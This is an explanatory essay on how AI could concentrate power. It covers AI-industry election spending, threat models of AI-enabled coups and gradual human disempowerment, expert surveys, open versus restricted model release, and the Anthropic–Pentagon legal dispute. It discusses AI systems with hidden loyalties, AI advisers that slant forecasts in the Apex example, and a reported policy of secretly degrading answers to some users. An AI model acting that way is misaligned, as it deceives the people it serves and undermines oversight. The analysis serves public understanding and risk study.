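People could leave an AI agent more easily if they could take their history and preferences with them, if rival agents had access to the same phones and services, and if no single company controlled the technical standards that agents use to deal with shops. The Autorité de la concurrence recommends all three. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* (Bologa, 2026) reports that on 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services access to 11 Android features that Google's own services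 use. Bologa supports such access but points out that it also allows another company to read people's messages and act for them, so some of Google's security objections may be sound.

Easy switching does not guarantee that an agent serves its user. A shopper can tell that an agent is slow, but probably can't tell that it left out cheaper boots because the seller paid no commission. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For* therefore proposes requiring agents either to work for their users or to make clear that they work for a company.

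### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the 2026 US midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

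Two rival networks spent most of the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit but stipulated that the money could not pay for election campaigns.

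The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a candidate who had co-written a state law on AI safety, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

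In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on South Carolina's Senate race, where the Republican they backed lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

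The cryptocurrency industry, whose methods the AI networks copied, did badly too. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. These defeats are weak evidence that the money had no effect, because most Republicans backed by each AI network lost, and 2026 may have been a bad year for Republicans. But the defeats do count against the idea that an industry can buy the Congress it wants.

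Influence doesn't always require winning elections. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of the crypto committees' power comes from lawmakers' fear of them, which the losses have probably reduced. Access to officials may matter more. The New Republic cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials and senior Republican aides call Andreessen and Horowitz's firm before anyone else outside government when considering moves that affect AI. The industry could also afford to spend far more, since the $79 million spent on congressional races is less than Anthropic spends on computing in a day.

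The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders are not reassured by the split between the networks. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic both profit from the belief that their products are so powerful that controlling them is the world's most important problem. On this view, Anthropic's support for regulation is mostly marketing, because stricter rules suit a company that sells itself as careful.

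This explanation is possible, but Schneier and Sanders offer no direct evidence about motives. The networks also disagree on an important question, whether states may regulate AI. A company can benefit from a rule that also protects the public, so the rule should be judged on its merits.

Schneier and Sanders regard the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies as the greatest existential risk society faces. They fear that campaigns against data centres distract from this risk, since companies can do without some sites. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued the town of 3,000 people and got a settlement that let them build. Schneier and Sanders want to tax AI computation, limit corporate money in politics, and develop AI under public control.

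They also predict that AI companies will try to capture the value that whole industries now create. Competition makes this harder. If several companies can replace a $100 legal service with one that costs them $5 to provide, they will undercut one another, and most of the $95 saving will go to clients. A single supplier, or a few that avoid competing on price, could keep most of it. The rapid turnover among models suggests that clients would do well at present, but chip makers and cloud companies face fewer rivals and could take a larger share of the saving.

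## What power could AI give that platforms do not?

Platform companies are powerful, but they depend on their staff. It takes 1.5 million people to run Amazon, as Rose Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. If AI could do the work of such employees, the companies' owners would need far fewer people to agree with them.

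Rulers depend on cooperation too. In March 1920, a group of German nationalists seized Berlin with the help of soldiers and declared a new government. Civil servants refused to carry out its orders, workers went on strike, and the government collapsed within days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their police and armies. A government that relies on soldiers can't do too much harm to their families, and the soldiers can refuse to fire, but automated weapons would weaken both limits.

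### A thousand officials or ten

Suppose a ruler gives an illegal order to 1,000 officials, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. If AI does most of the work and the ruler needs only 10 officials, that chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent.

This calculation leaves out what happens after someone refuses. On average, 10 of the 1,000 officials would refuse, and the ruler might simply dismiss them and carry on with the other 990. A refusal does more good if it warns other people, as the leaks about Elon Musk's posts on X did.

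The calculation also assumes that officials decide independently. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research into coups suggesting that soldiers are influenced by visible signs of who is in control and by how much support they expect each side to get. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that all the officials refuse together and a 99 percent chance that they all obey. Each official is as likely to refuse as before, but the chance that nobody refuses is now 99 percent, whether there are 1,000 officials or 10. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other troops not to intervene. Imitation can also help resistance, because a few public refusals may encourage thousands more.

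AI systems might also refuse illegal orders if developers train them to, perhaps more reliably than a frightened official would. But copies of one model will tend to make the same decision, so 990 copies give little more protection than one. If the model has a 50 percent chance of refusing and the ruler still needs 10 officials, the chance that nobody refuses is about 45 percent. A ruler who controls the model may also be able to retrain it.

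### Hadshar's three routes

No country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Hadshar worries that a handful of people could one day make all the important decisions. She describes three ways this could happen and thinks they are most dangerous in combination.

In an AI-enabled power grab, a small group uses AI to take over an existing institution, such as a government. Mature democracies almost never have coups, partly because so many people would have to take part. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry about AI systems that obey a particular leader (a head of state, general or company executive) instead of the law, systems with hidden loyalties, and powerful systems that only a few people can use.

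Hadshar expects armies to be careful about automation, but fears that competition between countries could rush them. She also accepts that taking over even one very powerful government would be a long way from controlling the world.

Another route is economic dominance. A company or country with a monopoly on the best AI might grow until it was richer than everyone else combined. If a company with 1 percent of the world's income grew by 50 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, it would have half the world's income after about 12 years and 99 percent after about 24. But it would have to keep its lead throughout, and leads in AI have so far been short-lived. Governments would also have years to tax the company or break it up.

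The remaining route is to interfere with what people can know. Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which provides the US government with AI advisers. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a competitor. Economic models running on Apex's systems predict that blocking it would ruin the economy and let China overtake the United States. When citizens ask their own AI assistants, which the two companies also make, the assistants defend the merger. The president drops the proposal.

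Changes to people's social media feeds have mostly had small effects on their opinions, which gives some reason to doubt that AI will be very persuasive. Hadshar herself says it isn't clear how persuasive AI will become. But Apex doesn't have to change many voters' minds, because its systems supply the forecasts officials base their decisions on. AI advisers might also favour their makers by accident if nobody checks how training has affected their advice.

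*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that help governments exercise authoritarian control, and finds that they did not have to be advanced or even very accurate. For example, a police force can intimidate people with a system that often picks the wrong suspect. The systems had similar features in democracies and dictatorships, including centralised personal data, too much reliance on automated decisions, and gaps in oversight.

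### When a state stops needing its citizens

Norbert Wiener feared that machines would leave the average person with nothing to sell. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) adds that such a person would have less influence over the state. It argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because these people produce profits and taxes, and can threaten the powerful by voting or rebelling. A government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to build schools, but it loses that reason if AI does the work.

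Drago and Laine compare AI with oil. A rentier state gets most of its income from a natural resource instead of from taxing its citizens' work. Such states often neglect their people, which is part of what economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine think AI could have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and still takes workers to extract.

Their own examples show that the curse is not inevitable. By their figures, the Norwegian state gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining. Norwegians are among the richest and freest people in the world, while nearly three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter more than the amount. But unlike Norway, a fully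 automated economy would not need its people's work.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea also differ, though neither is a democracy and each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers' policies reflect the threats they see to their own power. A ruler who does not need people's taxes may still build clinics to prevent a revolt. The comparison between AI and oil is therefore most worrying if AI also makes revolts easy to suppress.

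Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the state, the economy and culture. Wages make up about 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of the economy. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers. If AI earned most of the income, and companies and AI systems did most of the buying, businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

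Disempowerment could be mild or severe. In the milder case, people might be rich and live in a safe, well-run country but have little say in how it develops. In the more severe case, they could not afford land, energy or food because AI systems could pay more for the same resources.

A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues agree that this would help people live, but warn that citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This does not seem to be a good reason to reject redistribution, since people without wages would be even weaker without the payments, but it does show that an income is not enough to protect people from those who provide it. People might be more secure if they owned part of the AI economy and the state could not easily take it away.

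Officials could lose influence in the same way as citizens. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes officials who still sign every decision while AI infrastructure determines which policies are feasible. If a welfare department could no longer pay benefits without one company's AI system, a minister who wanted to change the rules would first have to find out whether the system could apply the new ones.

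### Does anyone have to intend it?

In all these accounts, the need for human cooperation stops being a check on power, but they differ on whether anyone has to be trying to take control.

| Danger | Who would gain power | Does anyone have to intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | The group that seizes control | Yes |
| Economic dominance | A very rich company or country | No, although someone might |
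| Interference with what people know | Whoever controls AI and information | Not always |
| Intelligence curse | States and companies that control AI | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Possibly AI systems instead of people | No |

Drago and Laine argue that incentives can make people powerless without anyone planning it. A company that replaces its junior staff wants to cut costs, and a government that neglects schools wants to spend the money elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that the owners may also lose control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies the gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by the actions of many AI systems.

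Safeguards against a deliberate seizure of power may not prevent people from losing power gradually. An inspector might discover that a military AI system secretly obeys a company's founder, but would find nothing wrong with a thousand AI systems that each did exactly what their owners asked, even if together they left most people without work or influence. Stopping this gradual loss would require people to give up some of the benefits of automation, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete plan for stopping it.

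The dangers can also lead to one another. Citizens who had lost their economic importance would find it harder to resist a coup, and the leaders of a successful coup might automate the civil service so that nobody could remove them.

### Rivals and the spread of AI

Several companies, in at least two countries, compete to build the best AI. Any one that tried to dominate the others would face opponents with similar technology, which is a good reason to doubt that a single company will soon control everything.

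Hadshar replies that AI research might become automated. Suppose AI capability doubles every year. A company with a six-month lead then has AI about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest competitor's. If AI systems did the research and capability doubled every month, the same lead would make its AI 64 times as capable. There is no agreed unit of AI capability, so these figures only illustrate why the speed of progress matters. Hadshar accepts that the acceleration might be weak or end quickly, in which case competitors would catch up.

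Rival states can prevent one country from ruling the world, but they may not protect that country's people from their own government. The Soviet Union had powerful enemies for decades, yet its citizens were not free. Competition may even cause gradual disempowerment. Suppose a firm pays people to check its AI systems' decisions, and this adds 10 percent to its costs. If customers see no difference in the product, many will buy from a cheaper firm that skips the checks. Kulveit and colleagues expect armies and governments to face the same pressure.

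The spread of AI is another check on concentrated power, because open-weight models and falling prices give many people access to systems not far behind the best. But someone who can run one copy of a model is still much weaker than an organisation that can run millions. Cheap AI also makes it easier for every employer to replace workers. The spread of AI could therefore make a coup harder but speed up gradual disempowerment.

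80,000 Hours notes that people who fear AI might turn on them would be less willing to use it to seize power. A group that replaced its soldiers with AI systems, for example, would have to rely on those systems to hand over control afterwards. This deterrent weakens as AI becomes more reliable, so making AI more obedient could make power grabs more tempting unless developers also made it refuse to help with them.

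### Hardware, votes and resistance

AI systems need chips, electricity and people to maintain them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that people keep some bargaining power as long as AI depends on them in these ways. On this view, we should monitor how much AI still needs people as well as how capable it is.

The argument assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. That may happen slowly, because a model can be very good at mathematics and still depend on factories that took decades to develop. But only people who control something that AI cannot get elsewhere have the bargaining power. That might include engineers at the chip-equipment maker ASML, but not the boot shop's owner.

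*How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will retain the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Voters can be influential without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while mattering less. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws, advise on them and carry them out. A government that did not need its citizens would also lose less by restricting their rights. The example of pensioners, who keep their rights after they stop working, only partly answers this, because they live in states that still depend on the work of younger people, who expect to retire one day themselves. Nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly any citizens were economically useful.

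People may also resist long before that. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as if it developed by itself. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it. If millions of people expect to lose their jobs, they may strike, elect different politicians or refuse to use AI. In 2026, American voters rejected nearly all the proposed data centres on the ballot, which suggests that such resistance is realistic.

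Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether people would notice and coordinate resistance. They expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and countries that restrict AI to fall behind those that do not. The timing of resistance therefore matters, because a strike can stop a factory now but would achieve little once machines did all the work.

Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and he does not conclude that society will be safe. His criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but some of the alternatives also end with power in few hands. For example, a government might take emergency powers in response to unrest.

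### When would concentration be a catastrophe?

A few companies could control most advanced AI without causing a lasting disaster. Standard Oil dominated American oil refining for decades, and the US Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. Critics of the more alarming scenarios can reasonably ask what would prevent a similar recovery from concentrated power over AI.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a condition in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over its long-term future and has no realistic way of getting it back. Letting AI make important decisions is not enough to establish this, because people may still be able to replace the system or change the rules. The paper calls for evidence for each step from the first transfer of authority to the loss of every way to reverse it. Evidence that one company has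 a large market share supports only an early part of the argument that disempowerment would be permanent.

80,000 Hours gives three reasons why extreme concentration could last:

- **Strikes and revolts would lose their force.** If machines did all the work and the fighting, people would have no labour to withhold and little chance of winning by force.
- **A regime could outlive its leader.** Dictators die, but AI systems might continue to carry out a dictator's wishes.
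- **A single world power would have no outside enemies.** Many oppressive governments have fallen after losing wars.

The first reason requires almost complete automation. The second requires AI systems that keep following one person's wishes through centuries of repairs and changing circumstances, and nobody has tested whether they would. The last requires one government to defeat or absorb all the others. The rulers might also quarrel among themselves. Lasting control is therefore harder to achieve than a coup, but not impossible.

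The harm would depend on the rulers. Between 1975 and 1979 the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population, and a few people with unchecked power could again commit atrocities. They might instead share the wealth that AI produced. Hadshar also mentions that perfectly secure rulers might have less reason to persecute opponents, but she does not find this very reassuring. On the republican view of freedom, even a generous ruler would dominate everyone else.

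### What experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries on how serious these dangers are. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read one another's anonymous answers in between. Of the 272 specialists, 214 completed all three rounds.

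One of the 24 risks in the survey was that AI would concentrate power and distribute its benefits unfairly. The experts estimated the harm only from risks they knew about. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

| Question about concentrated power | Result |
|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.47 |
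| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 without extra safeguards | 18% |
| Chance with practical, cost-effective safeguards | 11% |
| Experts who put it among their three greatest concerns | 23.5% |

The severity score was the fourth highest, only 0.02 points below the top. Weapons and cyberattacks were the only risk that more experts named among their three greatest concerns, at 26.8 percent. If the experts had each picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5 percent would have named any given risk.

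The 18 percent figure covers more than the chance that someone will use AI to become a dictator. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something such as democracy. An expert who expected AI to make inequality much more expensive for society could give a high number without expecting a coup.

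The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 12.1 to 24.8 percent. That interval reflects only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

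*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a smaller European study, asked specifically about democracy. It used a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that explores disagreements instead of seeking consensus. Of the 203 experts invited, 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. In the first round, in April and May 2024, 22 people could each choose up to three of eight risks to democratic societies. Twelve (55 percent) chose the concentration of power in AI companies. Disinformation came next with ten votes, and the eight risks averaged about seven votes each.

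The panel was so small that if two members had changed their minds, disinformation could have been level or ahead. Only two of the 22 worked in industry, and people at AI companies might have answered differently. Several panellists said they were more concerned about near- and medium-term harm to society than about threats to human existence. Their answers are therefore better evidence of concern about a gradual loss of accountability than about a permanent takeover. The question mentioned only companies, so the result does not show how many panellists feared that a government would misuse AI.

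## Is it safer to spread advanced AI widely or to keep it in few hands?

In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, more experts named weapons and cyberattacks among their greatest concerns than any other risk, and concentrated power came next. The obvious way to reduce either danger increases the other. Restricting the most capable AI to a few organisations makes it harder for criminals to get, but everyone else has to rely on those organisations' judgment. If anyone can use it, no company or government controls access, but nobody can keep it from people who want to do harm.

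Suppose one person in a million would use a powerful model to attempt a serious attack. If 100 million people have the model, about 100 of them will try. If 50 companies with 1,000 employees each have it, there is about a 5 percent chance that any of those 50,000 people will try. This is the simplest argument for narrow access, but it leaves out what the companies' owners might do with a model that nobody else has.

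The argument for wide access is that most users are potential defenders. They can repair software, look for faults in the AI model and check what powerful people tell them. In Rose Hadshar's example of Apex AI, officials with an independent model could have tested the company's forecast that blocking its merger would ruin the economy.

How much defenders can do depends on the danger. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices within days, whereas a vaccine against a new disease takes months to develop and longer to distribute. A model that helped attackers and defenders equally might therefore be safe to share if it was mainly good at programming, but unsafe if it was mainly good at designing biological viruses.

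There are several positions between secrecy and complete openness:

| Arrangement | Who can use the model | Can the developer stop misuse later? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Yes |
| Vetted access | Organisations the developer chooses | Yes, by cutting off a customer |
| Public access with safeguards | Anyone, but the model refuses some requests | Partly, by closing accounts and tightening safeguards |
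| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | No |

A staged release moves a model down this table over time. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, this way in 2019. In February it withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released that version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

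Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and Apple; the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

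Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers because the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. The software developer Simon Willison noted that every major operating system and web browser had some of these flaws (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Others were less impressed, and InfoQ (2026) describes an online discussion of whether the announcement was hype or marketing, in which people recalled GPT-2.

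Anthropic briefed senior American officials before it let outsiders use the model, but it chose the partners itself. No American law required it to ask permission, and an organisation it left out could appeal only to Anthropic. Four of the five largest platform companies (all but Meta) were launch partners, which makes sense for security because their software runs on billions of devices. The boot shop also benefits if Microsoft makes Azure safer, but a small cloud company that competes with Azure was less likely to get the same help.

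The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders can use it. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a widely used program, and its maintainers can fix 150 a month. With a five-month lead, they will have fixed 750 before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic later described checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck, so giving the model to more people might have helped if they could write repairs, but would have achieved little if they only searched for flaws.

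Anthropic widened access in stages. It invited about 150 more organisations to use the Claude Mythos preview, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, and in June it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. By September it was offering one model in two versions, as mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains. The public version, Fable 5.1, refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to another model. Mythos 5.1 relaxes those safeguards for vetted defenders and researchers.

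### Who should decide?

The computer scientist Andy Konwinski co-founded Perplexity, a chatbot company that builds on other firms' models. In July 2026, he argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a handful of companies are deciding who may work on the most advanced AI and what research they may do. He accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but he objects that people treat central control as the safe choice without examining its dangers.

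Konwinski, who does not mention Mythos, uses the example of a policy that allowed Anthropic to secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. In his view, Anthropic's main fault was that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make", not that it chose badly.

That objection also applies to Mythos, but less strongly. Anthropic announced the Mythos restriction and lost sales because of it, whereas the other policy was hidden and protected Anthropic from competitors. Somebody also had to decide what to do with Mythos in April, and no public body was responsible for that decision. Releasing the model to everyone would also have been Anthropic's decision, and the company could not have undone any harm that resulted.

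Konwinski wants a research commons, in which universities, companies and public funders would give independent scientists enough computing power to work near the frontier. He argues that aviation and medicine became safer because many people could look for mistakes. He also points to the internet, whose designers chose open protocols that anyone could build on, though these did not stop Google and Amazon from becoming gatekeepers. A commons would also have to decide whom to admit and what to publish, and Konwinski does not say who would make those decisions if its researchers built something like Mythos.

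### Open-weight models and their dangers

The developer of an open-weight model cannot take it back after release. This limits the developer's power, but it also means that nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

In November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They write that in September an American AI developer found that the newest model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyber exploits without human help. It was about as capable at this as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model with computing that costs a few thousand dollars.

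The chairmen also describe attacks on several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This shows that criminals use open models, but the attacker might have succeeded without one.

The chairmen's other complaints are specific to China. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China warned that Chinese models covertly censor and manipulate information. The November report adds that ordinary tests may not reveal how a Chinese model differs from American ones, and that low prices could make American companies dependent on China.

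Dependence is less of a worry with open-weight models than with most foreign technology. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Airbnb runs them on American infrastructure and has not paid a Chinese developer. Alibaba could stop publishing new models, but it could not switch off the ones Airbnb already has. Dependence could still grow, because some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

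The chairmen want American open-weight models as an alternative to Chinese ones. These could reduce the risk of censorship and of dependence on China, but they would do little about misuse, because criminals could strip the safeguards from an equally capable American model just as easily.

Developers can copy a closed model's abilities without having its weights. The chairmen say that federal investigations found Chinese developers doing this to American models by using fake accounts to collect their answers. If so, keeping a model's weights secret delays the spread of its abilities but doesn't prevent it. Norbert Wiener expected much the same of his own research when he decided that suppressing it would only leave the work to less responsible people.

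The case for open weights is therefore strongest for models whose abilities are already widespread. Releasing another model that can answer customers' emails gives the boot shop another supplier and adds little danger, while releasing the first open model that can break into banks may add a great deal.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government, rather than companies, could decide who gets advanced AI. It answers to voters and courts, and it already controls other dangerous technologies. But it also has soldiers, police and prisons, so a government that misused AI could do more harm than most companies could. A dispute in 2026 tested what happens when a government and an AI company disagree.

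American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and could not see how the military used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

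In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to drop the two limits. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made surveillance possible on a scale that existing law did not foresee. On 24 February Hegseth gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that otherwise he would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

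On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He wrote that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Anthropic sued under two different laws, and the courts reached different results.

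| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law that covers sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person" |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

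In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum claiming that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. The government could not show how, and it no longer disputed that Anthropic has no access to the model once the military has installed it. The government's own behaviour also weakened its case. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security days before he called it a threat. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, a Pentagon official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

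The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic might have good motives but held that motives did not matter under the 2018 law. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the majority's reasoning that Anthropic cannot change an installed model but shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using an old version forever. The majority said the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor's open and honest restrictions, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat.

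The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal against Judge Lin's ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

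Each side accused the other of seeking power that nobody could check. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that the military cannot depend on an AI supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Unlike a president, Amodei cannot be voted out. If only one company could supply the model the military needed, its contract terms could bind the military almost like a law.

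In this case, though, the Pentagon had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, so the company could not veto anything. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose one of them. She objected to the wider punishment, which Anthropic said could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Unlike a private customer, a government can forbid thousands of other companies to buy from a supplier.

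Competition between AI companies protects the government from any one supplier, but it also weakens a supplier's refusal as a check on the government. If five companies could each build a surveillance system, and each independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is about 3 percent. A law that applied to every supplier would work better than separate refusals, and the people it protected would have some say in it through their representatives.

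The dispute gives some reason to think that the state is easier to hold in check than a company, since a judge blocked most of the government's measures within a month. No court could have reviewed Anthropic's choice of partners for Mythos in the same way. But this check depends on courts being willing to examine national security claims, and the appeals court largely deferred to the government.

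### What AI companies promise

Leaders of AI companies often say they should not have so much power. Amodei said in February 2026 that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge would not reduce their authority over Anthropic while they run it. Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists AI companies among those who might misuse AI to seize power.

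In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Outsiders can partly test whether Claude follows this rule by asking the public model for such help. But Anthropic can rewrite the constitution, which does not fully apply to some models the company trains for special purposes.

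Legal structures give these promises some force. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. Anthropic also gave a group of independent trustees the power to choose a majority of its board. But it said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the rules of this arrangement without the trustees' consent.

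A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had examined the change, and OpenAI agreed that its directors would put its mission before shareholders' interests on questions of safety and security. OpenAI has therefore made commitments to public officials as well as to itself, but enforcing them would require those officials to notice a breach and be willing to act on it.

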